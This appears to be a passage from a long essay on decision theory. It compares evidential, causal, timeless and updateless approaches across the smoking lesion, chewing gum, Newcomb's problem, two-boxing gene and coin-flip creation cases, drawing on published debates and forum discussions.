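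If she starts out undecided, one-boxing looks better and *x* falls. The gap narrows as *x* falls, and it reaches a tenth of a percentage point before *x* reaches zero. The two acts are then worth the same, so she stops. If *x* fell further, two-boxing would look better and *x* would rise again. For example, if the gap is 98 points at *x* = 0.5 and shrinks in proportion to *x*(1 − *x*), she stops with a probability of about 0.026% of taking both boxes. She would become certain of two-boxing only if she started out more than 99.97% sure of it. Skyrms described such a person as "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

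Huttegger asks why she should stop deliberating just because two acts look equally good. Her choice is still evidence about the box, so she may have more to learn about herself. In his model, *x* follows expected utility as before, but as she deliberates, P(full | one box) falls and P(full | both boxes) rises until they meet, and then they stay equal. This happens whether or not she is getting surer of what she will do. She may lean toward taking one box for a while, but she shifts toward taking both once the gap between the two probabilities is small enough. Huttegger shows that she ends up certain of taking both boxes from almost any starting point, provided the process is smooth and nothing else interferes.

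Suppose each round of thinking halves the gap. In Newcomb's problem, the gap starts at 98 points and takes ten rounds to fall below a tenth of a point. In the gum case, the gap between the gene's probability among chewers and among people who avoid gum starts at 80 points. If the two probabilities approach 50% from either side, chewing becomes the better act after four rounds, when the gap is still five points. So someone who thinks for at least four rounds but fewer than ten chews gum and takes one box. She gives TDT's answers because of when she stopped thinking, which is not a good reason for giving them.

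Huttegger assumes that the gap closes rather than deriving this from something more basic. He accepts that it may stay open, for instance if a person believes that the Predictor knows more about how she decides than she can learn by reflection. In his terms, such a person does not see herself as acting with "integrity", because she thinks that something besides her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she endorses is influencing her choice. He considers this position uncomfortable but not irrational.

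Many people who take one box would say that this is just Newcomb's problem. The Predictor is remarkable because it foresees what people will do while they are still unsure.

David Lewis conceded in 1981 that a fully rational agent can't face a Newcomb problem if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought a decision theory should also guide people who are only partly rational and can't tell how strong their desires are. Huttegger replies that CDT is demanding too, since it requires people to weigh every relevant causal relation, and that we should compare the best version of each theory. That is a fair way to compare EDT with CDT, but it doesn't help a person who has read the gum studies, can't tell what her genes have done to her, and wants to know whether to chew. EDT implies that she should avoid gum, which was the original objection to it.

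Khan confirms Huttegger's result for Newcomb's problem and finds that it doesn't matter exactly how the gap closes. It does matter in Death in Damascus. In this problem, Death has an appointment with Tereza tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, and has almost certainly predicted where she will be. Surviving is worth 10 to her, dying 0, and fleeing to Aleppo costs 1. Whichever city she leans toward, the other looks safer. A causal decision theorist who takes her own leanings into account settles on a 47.4% probability of fleeing.

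In Huttegger's model, Tereza stays if P(Death in Aleppo | stay) and P(Death in Aleppo | flee) add up to more than 0.9, and flees if they add up to less. This assumes that the two probabilities approach each other by the shortest path, which Khan considers plausible. If Death is right 99% of the time, the probabilities add up to 1, and she becomes certain to stay. She could reach 47.4% by thinking only if she left the shortest path and closed the gap between the probabilities at exactly the right moment. Khan calls an agreement reached this way "forced".

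Sobel illustrates another limit with an example in which he wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the theater has sold out. He also believes that the screen flashes a message too fast for him to notice when, and only when, there is popcorn, and that he will go to the lobby only if the message has influenced him. Going would therefore be evidence that there is popcorn. EDT inclines him to go, and this inclination makes him more confident that there is popcorn, so going looks better each time he recalculates. He may become nearly sure that there is popcorn whether or not he goes, at which point his choice no longer gives him evidence about it. But he reached this confidence through his own deliberation, and Sobel thinks he should stay in his seat.

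Neither example changes the conclusion about gum. Chewing is better with the gene and better without it, so once the gap has closed, the probability a person assigns to the gene doesn't matter. If gum protected carriers and harmed everyone else, the probability would matter, and a follower of EDT could go wrong just as Sobel's moviegoer does.

### Genes that nobody can feel

In *chocolate ice cream after all*, pallas objects that the tickle defense changes the case by replacing a gene that makes people *choose* gum with one that makes them *feel an urge* to choose it. If the gene acts on the choice itself, people have nothing to notice before they choose, and they can get the good news that they lack the gene only by refusing the gum.

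This would settle the matter if we could make sense of a gene that causes a choice directly. We can check by going through the ways such a gene might produce the choice.

Bas van Fraassen suggested a gene that acts after the decision, by affecting whether someone who intends to smoke actually does so. Wolfgang Schwarz discusses this case in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a 2021 blog post commenting on a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT. Ahmed replies that such a person is really choosing whether to *try* to smoke. Trying is not evidence of the gene, even if smoking is, so EDT tells her to try. Schwarz agrees, and the reply seems right, because the gene in this example doesn't affect the decision.

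A gene could also act through a desire that the person doesn't know about. Ahmed suggests that nobody could apply decision theory without knowing her own desires. Schwarz calls this confused, because decision theory requires only that people choose the act that is best by their actual beliefs and desires. Someone could always do this without being able to report any of those beliefs or desires.

Schwarz also does not think that deliberation must reveal the desire. As long as a person is only fairly confident that she will smoke, smoking would still be bad news. Once she is certain, it is no longer news, but by then she has made up her mind, and EDT can no longer assign a value to not smoking.

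Ahmed gives an argument that doesn't assume you know your desires. Suppose you know that smoking would be worse news than refraining, and that if you refrain, it will be for this reason. Refraining would then be evidence only that you follow EDT, which has nothing to do with the gene. So smoking isn't worse news, which contradicts the supposition.

Schwarz answers with a case in which you don't know whether smoking would be worse news. The gene causes cancer and also a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than avoid both. People without the gene like smoking only slightly. Everyone follows EDT, and nobody can observe their own desires.

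Suppose all carriers get cancer and nobody else does. Let cancer be worth −100 to everybody, and let smoking be worth 200 to carriers and 1 to others. If all the carriers smoke and nobody else does, smoking is perfectly correlated with cancer. A carrier then compares 200 − 100 = 100 for smoking with 0 for refraining, and smokes. A non-carrier compares 1 − 100 = −99 with 0, and refrains. The correlation therefore persists even though everyone knows about it, and the non-carriers give up a harmless pleasure to avoid a disease they were never going to get.

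Schwarz isn't fully convinced that his case is coherent. It requires people who learn nothing about the gene from their own inclinations, because a non-carrier who noticed that she was inclined to refrain could infer that she lacked it.

### Robots that do not know what they like

*Smoking Lesion Steelman* (Demski, 2017) builds such ignorance into its agents, which are two kinds of robots made in equal numbers. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, and the others value it at −1 because it costs them something. All the robots value being destroyed at −100. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, and leaves the others alone.

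Each robot has one module that holds its beliefs and another that makes its decisions. The decision module uses the robot's preferences, but the belief module has no access to them or to the decision module's workings. So a robot acts on its preferences without knowing what they are, and can learn about them only by seeing what it does. The robots know everything else about the set-up. They follow EDT, except that each has a tiny probability ε of smoking at random.

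If smoke-lovers smoked no more often than the others, smoking would not be evidence of anything, and every smoke-lover would want to smoke. If they all smoked, smoking would mean certain destruction, and none of them would want to. So they must settle somewhere in between. Suppose they smoke with probability *k*ε, and the others with probability ε. The chance that a robot seen smoking is a smoke-lover is *k*/(*k* + 1), while for a robot that doesn't smoke it stays very close to one half. A smoke-lover's expected utilities are

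smoke: 10 − 100*k*/(*k* + 1)

refrain: −50

These are equal when *k* = 1.5. So smoke-lovers smoke only slightly more often than they would by accident, and they nearly always give up 10 points without any benefit, because the hunter will come for them whether or not they smoke. A smoke-lover that followed CDT would keep the chance of destruction at one half for both choices, compare −40 for smoking with −50 for not smoking, and smoke. Demski argues that having the robots choose a policy as soon as they are built wouldn't help either, because they are no more ignorant of their preferences then than later.

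Demski admits that this is a bad way to design an agent, but he thinks it is a reasonable model of one part of people's ignorance about their own values. If so, the tickle defense fails for some people, and they do worse by following EDT.

The example doesn't show that CDT handles such ignorance correctly. In a comment on Demski's post, Johannes Treutlein changes the payoffs. Smoking now gives smoke-lovers 10 points of pleasure, followed by an illness that takes away 100. A smoke-lover that smokes therefore gets 10 if the hunter destroys it before the illness and −90 if it survives. Refraining is worth 0, and being destroyed is now worth 0 too. The other robots hate smoking and never do it. A smoke-lover that follows EDT reasons that if it smokes, it must be a smoke-lover and won't live to be ill, so it smokes and gains 10. One that follows CDT calculates 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and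 refrains.

Neither Demski nor Treutlein applies TDT to these cases, but we can treat the smoke-lovers' computation as we treated Louie's computation X. If it outputs "smoke", the smoke-lovers smoke and the other robots don't. By a smoke-lover's values, with an even chance of being either kind,

Demski's payoffs: smoke 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 0 = −45, refrain 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50

Treutlein's payoffs: smoke 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, refrain 0

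So the smoke-lover smokes in both cases, and smoking benefits it in both. TDT keeps the probability of being a smoke-lover at one half, so the robot doesn't refuse to smoke merely to avoid bad news. But TDT also keeps the link between being a smoke-lover and smoking, which CDT cuts when it sets the act directly. This difference changes the decision here, whereas in Louie's case it only changed a forecast from 48.5% to 50%.

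Another commenter defends the robot that refrains in Treutlein's version, arguing that a robot that can't tell which kind it is shouldn't risk smoking on the chance that it is a smoke-lover. But no robot of the other kind would take this risk, so no robot loses by taking it.

### What the people in the study knew

A follower of EDT who can't observe her desires may still have a reason to chew, because the people in the gum study might have decided differently from how she does. pallas distinguishes two cases. In the first, scientists tested the subjects' genes and then watched what they did, and the subjects had no idea that gum and the gene were connected. None of them avoided gum on the grounds that chewing would be bad news about their genes, so the study provides no evidence about people who avoid it for that reason.

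Someone who refuses gum for that reason is like a patient who gives the hospital a false address while waiting for biopsy results. She won't get a letter with bad news, but she would have given the same address whatever the biopsy showed, so the missing letter isn't evidence about her lungs. Likewise, the person deciding about gum still has a one-half probability of having the gum gene, so under EDT she compares 48.5% with 55% and chews.

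In the second case, the subjects knew everything that she knows, and some of them reasoned as she does. The study covers people like her, so the figures of 80.9% and 19.8% apply, and under EDT she should avoid gum.

She may not know which kind of study it was. Perhaps the subjects had heard that a taste for gum runs in families, or had guessed why the scientists were interested. Let *w* be her probability that the study's figures apply to her. She should chew if

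(1 − *w*) × 6.5 > *w* × 61.1

which holds when *w* is below about 9.6%. This is also the break-even weight in Nozick's proposal, because the sum is the same. So the subjects' ignorance is a fragile basis for chewing gum. A one-in-ten chance that they were as well informed as she is would be enough for EDT to forbid it.

A commenter replies that the second case is hardly possible, because informed subjects who decided by a theory they already held would have eliminated the correlation. On this view, anyone who reads about the correlation can infer that the subjects weren't reasoning the way she is.

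The reply is incomplete, because Schwarz's smokers know all the facts and follow the same theory, yet choose differently because their desires differ. But people who can observe their desires can take that into account. For someone who knows what she wants, her choice is evidence about the gene only if the gene makes carriers and non-carriers draw different conclusions from the same facts and desires.

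A gene would do this if it influenced which theory people believe, so that 90% of those persuaded to chew were carriers. A reader of the study can't check for this influence in advance, as she could for an urge, because she learns which argument persuades her only by making up her mind. Reconsidering doesn't help her either. If she leans toward avoiding gum, takes that as a sign that chewing is safe, and then chews, she joins the people who ended up chewing, 90% of whom have the gene.

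Eells knew that his defense did not cover this kind of cause. In a passage that Khan quotes, he assumes the agent believes that the hidden cause is too weak to affect which act is correct given his beliefs and desires. Whatever makes the agent rational, including his training and the rest of his genetic make-up, "will be overwhelming". This is reasonable to believe about a gene for throat abscesses, but a critic of TDT can describe a gene for which it is false.

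## The argument that a gene should be treated like a prediction

Suppose a gene affects how people reason about a choice, so that they can't detect its influence before they decide and the tickle defense doesn't apply. Critics of TDT argue that anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem should treat this gene as they treat the Predictor's forecast. Their argument has four premises:

1. In Newcomb's problem, your choice is correlated with the prediction because both depend on how you reason.
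2. A gene that shapes how you reason is correlated with your choice in the same way.
3. Your choice changes neither the prediction nor the gene.
4. If two correlations arise in the same way, and your choice changes neither of the things it is correlated with, you should count it as evidence about both or about neither.

So anyone who counts a choice as evidence about the prediction should also count it as evidence about the gene. If the correlation is strong enough and the gene is bad enough, that person should give up gum.

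Both sides can accept premise 3, since your genes and the contents of box B are settled before you choose. So a follower of TDT has to deny premise 2 or premise 4.

An exchange in *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* helps explain premise 1. After the Predictor has filled the boxes for a confirmed one-boxer, someone takes control of her and forces her to take both. Unless the Predictor foresaw this, the million is still there, because the forecast was about how she reasons. Similarly, someone forced to chew gum learns nothing about her genes. The exchange also limits premise 2 to genes correlated with the decision itself, not just with a liking for smoking or gum. It concludes that if there is such a gene, a one-boxer should not smoke.

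Premise 2 is hard to dismiss because Newcomb's problem doesn't specify how the Predictor works. The Predictor might simulate people, or it might only look for a brain structure that one-boxers have and two-boxers lack. One-boxers don't usually ask which method it uses before they give up the thousand dollars. If a brain structure is a good enough basis for the prediction, one can fairly ask why the DNA that builds the structure isn't.

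### The A,B-Game

In the A,B-Game, which pallas invented, you must press button A or button B. People with the gene G_A live to 100, and people with the gene G_B die of cancer at 40 on average. You are much younger than 40 and don't know which gene you have. A Predictor who is never wrong tells you that everyone who presses A has G_A and everyone who presses B has G_B.

pallas argues that one-boxers should press A, and should pay a lot of money to do so if necessary, because the two problems differ only in whether the label says "box" or "gene". The argument doesn't need a perfect Predictor. If the Predictor is right about a fraction *p* of the people who press each button, your expected age at death under EDT is

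press A: 100*p* + 40(1 − *p*)

press B: 40*p* + 100(1 − *p*)

so A is better by 60(2*p* − 1) years. That is 60 years for a perfect Predictor, 48 years for one who is right 90% of the time, and nothing for one who guesses. The price you would pay to press A should fall gradually as the Predictor gets worse.

If the probability of each gene stays at 50%, as it does in TDT's usual diagram, you can expect to live to 70 whichever button you press. A follower of TDT could therefore press A too. The theories conflict only if pressing A costs money. A follower of EDT might then pay her life savings to press it, while a follower of TDT would pay nothing.

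One commenter on the game complains that it moves the magic from the Predictor to the gene. In Newcomb's problem, we have to believe in a being with remarkable insight into people, while here we have to believe in a gene that makes people press the button associated with dying at 40, even if nobody is around to predict their choice.

Another commenter lists three ways to keep the Predictor's record perfect:

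- The Predictor offers the game only to people whose choices will match their genes. Someone who has already resolved to press A then learns from the offer that she has G_A, as if she had taken a free genetic test.
- The Predictor interferes with people's choices. Someone with G_B then ends up pressing B, whatever she had resolved to do.
- The Predictor changes people's genes to match their future choices, like the doctor who implanted the gum gene in people who were going to chew.

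Only the last of these gives a follower of TDT a reason to pay for button A, because it is the only one in which the gene depends on what she decides. In the other two, she can deny premise 2.

pallas accepts that not every correlation of this kind will do. Suppose that 90% of people with G_A press A without thinking, and that 10% of people with G_B press A because evidential reasoning tells them to. If the two genes are equally common, 90% of the people who press A have G_A. But everyone who presses A for evidential reasons has G_B, so a person who knows this can't get good news by reasoning her way to A. The A,B-Game avoids the difficulty because the Predictor's statement covers everyone who presses A, whatever their reasons.

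### The two-boxing gene

Caspar Oesterheld's *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* (2015) describes a case closer to the original. A study shows that most people who take both boxes have a certain gene and that one-boxers lack it. The Predictor looks at your DNA instead of simulating you or examining your brain. It puts $1,000,000 in box B if you don't have the gene and leaves the box empty if you do. Box A holds $1,000 as usual.

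Suppose that 90% of two-boxers have the gene and 90% of one-boxers don't. The expected values are then the same as in Newcomb's Soda. Under EDT, one box is worth $900,000 and both boxes are worth $101,000, so a follower of EDT takes one box. If the probability of having the gene stays at 50% whatever you do, the values are $500,000 and $501,000. On the usual reading, a follower of TDT takes both boxes, because the gene is neither an instance nor a prediction of her computation.

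The case has the same structure as the chewing gum problem. Taking box A corresponds to chewing gum, the two-boxing gene to CGTA, and an empty box B to an abscess. In Newcomb's Soda, Yudkowsky's friends all eventually chose vanilla, the counterpart of taking both boxes. Yet Oesterheld expected most readers of LessWrong, the forum where the problem appeared, to take one box. If people give opposite answers to problems with the same structure and the same numbers, something other than the structure must be affecting their intuitions.

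Oesterheld suspects that people picture the gum gene as causing an urge that they could easily overrule after reading the study. How the two-boxing gene works is less clear. It might make you certain that you don't have it, or make you fond of theories whose names begin with "C". Your tentative leanings don't reveal whether you have it, and the people in the study may, like you, have heard about an earlier study.

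A follower of EDT can ignore a gene study whose subjects knew nothing about the gene. A commenter argues that the same reasoning applies to predictions. If the Predictor has tested only people who chose on impulse, and it forecasts only impulses, then someone who has thought the problem through should take both boxes.

Some readers of the problem thought that TDT might recommend one box after all, and one suggested that a study of people who reason as you do could count as a simulation. Oesterheld had considered and rejected this, because the gum studies would then count as simulations too, and TDT might turn into EDT. The worry is reasonable, but the example of Louie shows that TDT can avoid this result. The carriers in his population all run the same computation, and supposing a different output for it doesn't change his probability of having the gene. A follower of TDT would take one box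 here only if her output affected something else, such as which gene the Predictor reads.

### How the Predictor picked the gene

Wei Dai discussed this possibility in a reply to Oesterheld, using his own theory, UDT. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an agent is a program that receives an input, consisting of all its memories and observations, and returns an output. It has a list of possible worlds, each described as a program and assigned a fixed probability. For each possible output, it works out how those worlds would run if it returned that output on that input, then returns the output with the best average result.

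The agent never removes a world from the list because of what it has observed. Suppose you have $100 and the Predictor tosses a coin. On heads, the Predictor asks you for the $100. On tails, it gives you $10,000 if you would have paid on heads. If you see heads and consider only worlds where the coin landed heads, you will keep the money. If you follow UDT, you still count both worlds. Paying leaves you with an average of 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050, and refusing leaves you with $100, so you pay.

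Wei Dai argues that the right choice in the two-boxing gene problem depends on how the Predictor picked the gene. If followers of UDT take one box, their genes won't be associated with two-boxing. If they take both, the genes that lead people to follow UDT will be two-boxing genes. A follower of UDT determines which case holds by her choice, so she should ask what the Predictor would do in each.

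We can test this with a population of 100 people, each of whom has one of three genes. Sixty have gene U, which leads them to follow UDT. Thirty have gene T, a compulsion to take both boxes, and ten have gene O, a compulsion to take one. First suppose the Predictor finds out which genes are correlated with two-boxing, checks each person for the most common of them, and puts a million dollars in the box of everyone who lacks it.

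| | UDT outputs "one box" | UDT outputs "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Genes that go with two-boxing | T | U and T |
| Gene the Predictor reads | T | U |
| Full boxes | 70 | 40 |
| Winnings of each follower of UDT | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Followers of UDT should take one box to keep their own gene from becoming the one the Predictor reads. *Did EDT get it right all along?* describes the genes as an indirect simulation of UDT, because what the Predictor learns from them depends on what UDT recommends.

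Now suppose that the Predictor picks one of the three genes at random. It fills 40 boxes if it picks U, 70 if it picks T and 90 if it picks O, whatever the followers of UDT decide. Each of them has a two-thirds chance of a full box, so the expected winnings are

one box: 2/3 × $1,000,000 = $666,667

both boxes: 2/3 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $667,667

and they should take both. The gene may happen to go with two-boxing, but the Predictor didn't pick it for that reason.

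The answer for a random gene depends on UDT's refusal to update. Suppose an agent considers only worlds where the gene the Predictor picked goes with two-boxing. If the followers of UDT take one box, that gene must be T, and they all get $1,000,000. If they take both, the gene is equally likely to be U or T, and they average $501,000. One-boxing looks much better on these figures, but only because it changes which worlds meet the condition, without putting money into any more boxes. Someone who already rejects "managing the news" will think UDT is right to ignore this advantage, but a follower of EDT won't.

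How many people have each gene also matters when the Predictor searches for a gene. If only 20 people had gene U, 30 had gene T and 50 had gene O, the Predictor would check for T whatever UDT recommended. Followers of UDT would then find a million dollars in box B either way and should take both boxes. So taking only box B makes sense only if the result of the Predictor's search for a two-boxing gene depends on what people like you decide.

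Oesterheld objected that a randomly chosen gene is a poor match for the gum case. The body always reads CGTA, and in his problem the Predictor always reads the two-boxing gene. But suppose the Predictor always reads U, whatever anyone decides. Followers of UDT then always find box B empty, so they get $1,000 by taking both boxes and nothing by taking only box B. A choice of gene favors one-boxing when it responds to people's decisions, and the body's reading of CGTA doesn't respond to them.

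He also suggested that followers of UDT who refused gum could affect whether their genes include CGTA. In the small population, a different output from UDT changes whether U counts as a two-boxing gene, but not who has U. "The people with the two-boxing gene" can refer to different people depending on what UDT recommends, even though everyone's DNA stays the same.

Wei Dai called the link between chewing gum and abscesses a coincidence, since no process picks out genes that go with chewing and then gives abscesses to the people who have them. In Yudkowsky's story, the link isn't quite a coincidence, because natural selection may have given carriers the habit of chewing as protection. But carriers were already prone to abscesses, and their chewing didn't lead selection to make them so. The scientists who discovered CGTA did search for a gene that goes with chewing, but finding it didn't make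 anyone ill.

Wei Dai therefore denies premise 2 for a gene that the Predictor picked at random, and accepts the critics' conclusion for one that it picked because of what people like you do. His reply can also explain why people want to take one box in Oesterheld's problem. Suppose you have gene U in the original population, and you think there is a probability *s* that the Predictor searched for the most common two-boxing gene. Otherwise it picked at random. One-boxing is better if

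*s* × $999,000 > (1 − *s*) × $1,000

which holds when *s* is above 0.1%. Anyone who suspects even slightly that the Predictor chose the gene for its connection with two-boxing has a good reason to take one box. That suspicion is natural in a story about a Predictor, and there is no reason for it in a story about throats.

### A marker in the source code

Others reject premise 2 regardless of how the gene was picked. A commenter on Oesterheld's post argues that your decision can "logically influence" whether you are a person who takes one box, which is what the Predictor forecasts in the original problem, but not whether you have a gene.

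An evidentialist replied that if everyone who takes one box lacks the gene, then your taking one box logically implies that you lack it. This is true, but the implication depends on a fact about the population. In Andy's case, the copy's choice follows from Andy's choice because they run the same computation, so we don't need to survey other people to know that Andy and the copy will choose alike. But the reply has some force against one-boxers who know only that the Predictor has an excellent record, because their evidence about box B also comes from a survey.

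Another commenter illustrates the difference with computer programs. Suppose every program has a variable named TMP3 in its source code. Programs where TMP3 is "true" tend to take one box in this problem, and programs where it is "false" tend to take both. The Predictor reads only TMP3. A program that inspected its own code could find the value and then take both boxes whichever it was, gaining $1,000. A program facing the original Predictor can't do this, because the Predictor will have foreseen whatever it concludes from inspecting its code. On this view, a program's code is its reasoning rather than an outside influence on it, while TMP3 is only a marker that correlates with that reasoning.

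The evidentialist answered that a program in this problem isn't allowed to look at its own code, just as you aren't allowed to look at your genes. And if TMP3 guarantees the choice, a program that found the value "true" would take one box anyway, perhaps by reconsidering and changing its decision. The commenter who invented TMP3 admitted that he might take one box himself, because he wasn't sure enough of his reasoning.

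Both are right about different versions of TMP3. If the variable plays no part in how a program reasons, a careful program has no reason to expect its choice to match the variable, and it can take both boxes even under EDT. If the variable affects every step of the reasoning, so that no argument can lead to a choice that doesn't match, reading the variable is a crude way of predicting the program. In the hard cases between these two, the variable makes some arguments more persuasive without settling the outcome, and programs with different values may reach different conclusions from the same facts. EDT counts the choice as evidence about TMP3, and TDT doesn't, because the variable would be the same even if the computation had another output.

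The same commenter gives the example of people who sneeze when they look at a bright light, a reflex that is partly genetic. The Predictor gives you $1,000,000 if you have the gene, then makes you stare at a bright light and gives you another $1,000 if you don't sneeze. If you can hold back a sneeze, you should. An evidentialist can agree, because you would feel the sneeze coming (the tickle defense), but this makes the example a weak test for cases where people can't feel the gene's influence.

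### Copying the speech of the rich

A commenter on *chocolate ice cream after all* argues that we shouldn't treat all reliable forecasts alike, because a sensible decision depends on why the forecast is reliable. Suppose that rich people in your country tend to have a distinctive accent because of a mysterious gene for having rich parents. Even if you want to be rich, you can't acquire the gene by practicing the accent.

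Obviously not, and the example suggests a reason to deny premise 2. The accent is a sign of the gene, but whether someone has the gene doesn't depend on whether they decide to copy the accent. The Predictor's forecast does depend on how people decide, so the two correlations arise in different ways, even though both let an observer guess accurately.

pallas agrees that practicing the accent would be foolish, but for another reason. To use a study as a forecast, you need to know how accurately it describes the people in it, and also how well those people represent someone in your position. Nobody in the survey of accents was practicing in order to have rich parents, so the survey has no forecasting power for someone who does. If we stipulated that it did, so that even deliberate imitators nearly always turned out to have the gene, pallas would count the accent as good news.

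The commenter answered with another example. You observe the children in two preschools and find that nearly all the children from the first grow up richer than those from the second. You can then predict a child's wealth from the building the child is in. The commenter asked whether you should take your own child to the first building at the time of day when you made the observations, and then go home.

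An evidentialist can again say that a child who only visits the building doesn't represent the children in the study. But to say this, she has to consider why the pupils became rich, whether through good teaching or wealthy families, and see that a short visit involves neither. So in ordinary cases, she needs to know about causes as much as her opponent does. She uses that knowledge to decide whether the forecast applies to her, and acts on it if it does. Her opponent also asks whether the predicted outcome depends on her decision.

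pallas has a good reply. In Newcomb's problem, you don't know what makes the Predictor reliable, and one-boxers take one box anyway. If they needed to know the mechanism before counting a correlation, they would have to suspend judgment about the problem that made one-boxing attractive in the first place.

One way to meet this challenge is to assign probabilities to the possible mechanisms. A commenter considers three. The Predictor may have examined your brain and foreseen your decision, with probability *a*. It may have guessed independently of your decision, with probability *b*. Or it may have altered your brain to make you choose as it wished, in which case your deliberation now makes no difference. One-boxing is better if

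*a* × $999,000 > *b* × $1,000

so *a* needs to be only about a thousandth of *b*. (The commenter recommends two boxes whenever *a* is smaller than *b*, which is too hasty with these payoffs.) A one-boxer who doesn't know how the Predictor works can therefore take one box without counting every correlation, as long as she gives a small probability to real foresight.

This approach can give a different answer from EDT even when the Predictor is almost always right. Suppose you know that the Predictor controls people's choices 99.8% of the time and tosses a coin to make its forecast the other 0.2% of the time, so it is right in 99.9% of cases. If you follow EDT, you compare an expected $999,000 for one box with $2,000 for both, and you take one. If you instead ask what depends on your decision, you find that it matters only in the 0.2% of cases where the Predictor guessed. Deciding to take both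 boxes gains you $1,000 in those cases, or $2 on average across all cases.

The strength of a correlation can also be evidence about the mechanism behind it. One commenter on Oesterheld's post would take both boxes if the gene matched people's choices about 70% of the time, because he would expect to be one of the exceptions. If the figure were 99.9%, he would conclude that "gene" was another name for a person's brain state, and might take one box. A follower of EDT who thought the 70% figure applied to her would expect $700,000 from taking one box and $301,000 from taking both, so she would take one box, as she would at 99.9%.

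pallas finally tries to do without a mechanism altogether. Imagine a Predictor, whose statements are always true, who announces that everyone who picks a carrot from a certain basket will soon die of a heart attack. In some strange world, this could be true by sheer accident, with nothing connecting the carrots to the deaths. A follower of EDT would leave the carrot alone. A critic replies that on hearing such an announcement, you should sooner believe that the Predictor was wrong than that you lived in this world. pallas thinks you should infer that there probably is some mechanism after all, such as poison, and then a follower of TDT would leave the carrot too.

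The two theories disagree about the carrot only if you are certain that the deaths are accidental and that you would be the next to die. A truthful Predictor could in principle make you certain of both. A follower of TDT who wanted a carrot would then have to eat it. She would be denying more than premise 2, because she would be ignoring a forecast she accepted as true of herself.

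## Decisions fixed in advance by a coin, or by the past

Disputes about genes are hard to settle partly because nobody says exactly how the gene affects people's choices. In 2017, Johannes Treutlein tried to remove that uncertainty in *Did EDT get it right all along?* by replacing the gene with a coin. He thinks EDT gives the right answer in his problem and TDT the wrong one.

### A coin toss before you existed

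In the Coin Flip Creation problem, the Predictor offers you the usual two boxes and tells you that it tossed a coin on the day it created you. If the coin landed heads, it made you so that you would take only box B in this problem, and it put $1,000,000 in that box. If tails, it made you so that you would take both boxes, and it left box B empty. You don't know how the coin landed or how the Predictor ensured your choice. It may have given you EDT or CDT to decide with, or added one fixed rule to an ordinary messy brain.

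A follower of EDT takes one box, because if she does, the coin must have landed heads and she gets $1,000,000, whereas if she takes both, it must have landed tails and she gets $1,000. She still takes one box if 1% of the Predictor's creations do the opposite of what it intended. The expected value is then $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, as in Newcomb's problem.

A follower of CDT keeps the probability of heads at one half, compares an expected $500,000 from taking one box with $501,000 from taking both, and takes both boxes. Treutlein argues that a follower of TDT does the same, because a coin toss is not a computation and choosing what a computation outputs does not determine how the coin landed.

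We can check this with Louie's diagram, putting the coin in place of the gene. Call the computation of people made on heads H, and that of people made on tails T. The average winnings of everyone the Predictor might make are

| | T outputs "both boxes" | T outputs "one box" |
|---|---|---|
| H outputs "one box" | $500,500 | $500,000 |
| H outputs "both boxes" | $501,000 | $500,500 |

Each computation adds $500 to the average by outputting "both boxes", whatever the other one outputs. So on this diagram TDT recommends two-boxing, and anyone who follows it in Treutlein's problem must have been created after the coin landed tails and will get $1,000.

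A commenter who defends FDT doesn't think this counts against the theory. People created when the coin lands tails couldn't have done better by following EDT, because the Predictor would then have made them two-box in some other way. They are poor because of how the coin landed, and two-boxing only gained them the thousand.

### A simulation after the toss

Treutlein's second version begins in the same way, but after making you, the Predictor simulates your decision and puts the million in box B only if the simulation takes one box. The simulation runs your computation, so a follower of TDT should now take one box, and Treutlein expects the same of UDT. Yet people made on heads still get $1,000,000 and people made on tails still get $1,000. He finds it confusing that the best choice should change even though the correlation between choices and winnings stays the same.

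Others have complained about sudden changes of this kind. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* lists "implausible discontinuities" among the problems with FDT.

The correlation is the same in both versions only if the Predictor never makes a mistake in building people. Suppose it sometimes does, and that the simulation reproduces the mistake. Then the winnings are

| | Coin decides what is in the box | Simulation decides |
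|---|---|---|
| Made to take one box, takes one | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Made to take one box, takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Made to take both boxes, takes both | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Made to take both boxes, takes one | $0 | $1,000,000 |

Someone made to take both boxes would lose $1,000 by taking only one in the coin version, but would gain $999,000 by doing so in the simulation version. TDT responds to this difference in what would happen if people chose differently.

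An evidentialist can answer that the Predictor in Treutlein's problem makes no mistakes, so the second and fourth rows describe people who don't exist. But a follower of TDT always compares outputs that her computation doesn't have, and anyone who accepts that method should expect the simulation to matter. The changed verdict is a defect only if correlation is all that matters, and the two sides disagree about that.

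Nor is the change as abrupt as it looks. Suppose there is a probability *s* that the Predictor used the simulation to fill the box, and that otherwise it used the coin. Under TDT, one-boxing is better by

*s* × $1,000,000 − $1,000

so the advantage grows smoothly with *s*, and it passes zero at 0.1%. Only the recommended act jumps, as it must in any theory when one option overtakes another.

### The pupils of three teachers

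A commenter on Treutlein's post imagines three teachers who raise orphans. One teaches CDT, one teaches EDT, and one teaches a theory like TDT. The Predictor tosses its coin six times, gets three heads and three tails, and sends each teacher one heads child and one tails child. When the children grow up and face the boxes, one pupil of each teacher takes one box and gets the million, and the other takes both and gets $1,000. Each pair averages $500,500, whichever theory they learned. The commenter argues that EDT shouldn't get credit for its successful pupil, because its other pupil also meant to take one box and mysteriously found herself taking both.

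Treutlein replies that if the lessons changed how the children decide, they would destroy the link between the coin and the choice. If the link survives, the Predictor must have made each child so that she would end up believing whatever fits the coin. A child made on tails would find the case for EDT unconvincing and take both boxes, without feeling that anything had overruled her. He jokingly suggests that the commenter's own resistance to EDT may show that he lives in the tails world.

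This explains away the mysterious experience, but the teachers still can't raise anyone's income. Children who end up as evidentialists get rich because of the coin. The comparison doesn't clearly favor TDT, though, because in the simulation version half of each teacher's pupils would also win, whatever they learned, yet a follower of TDT takes one box there.

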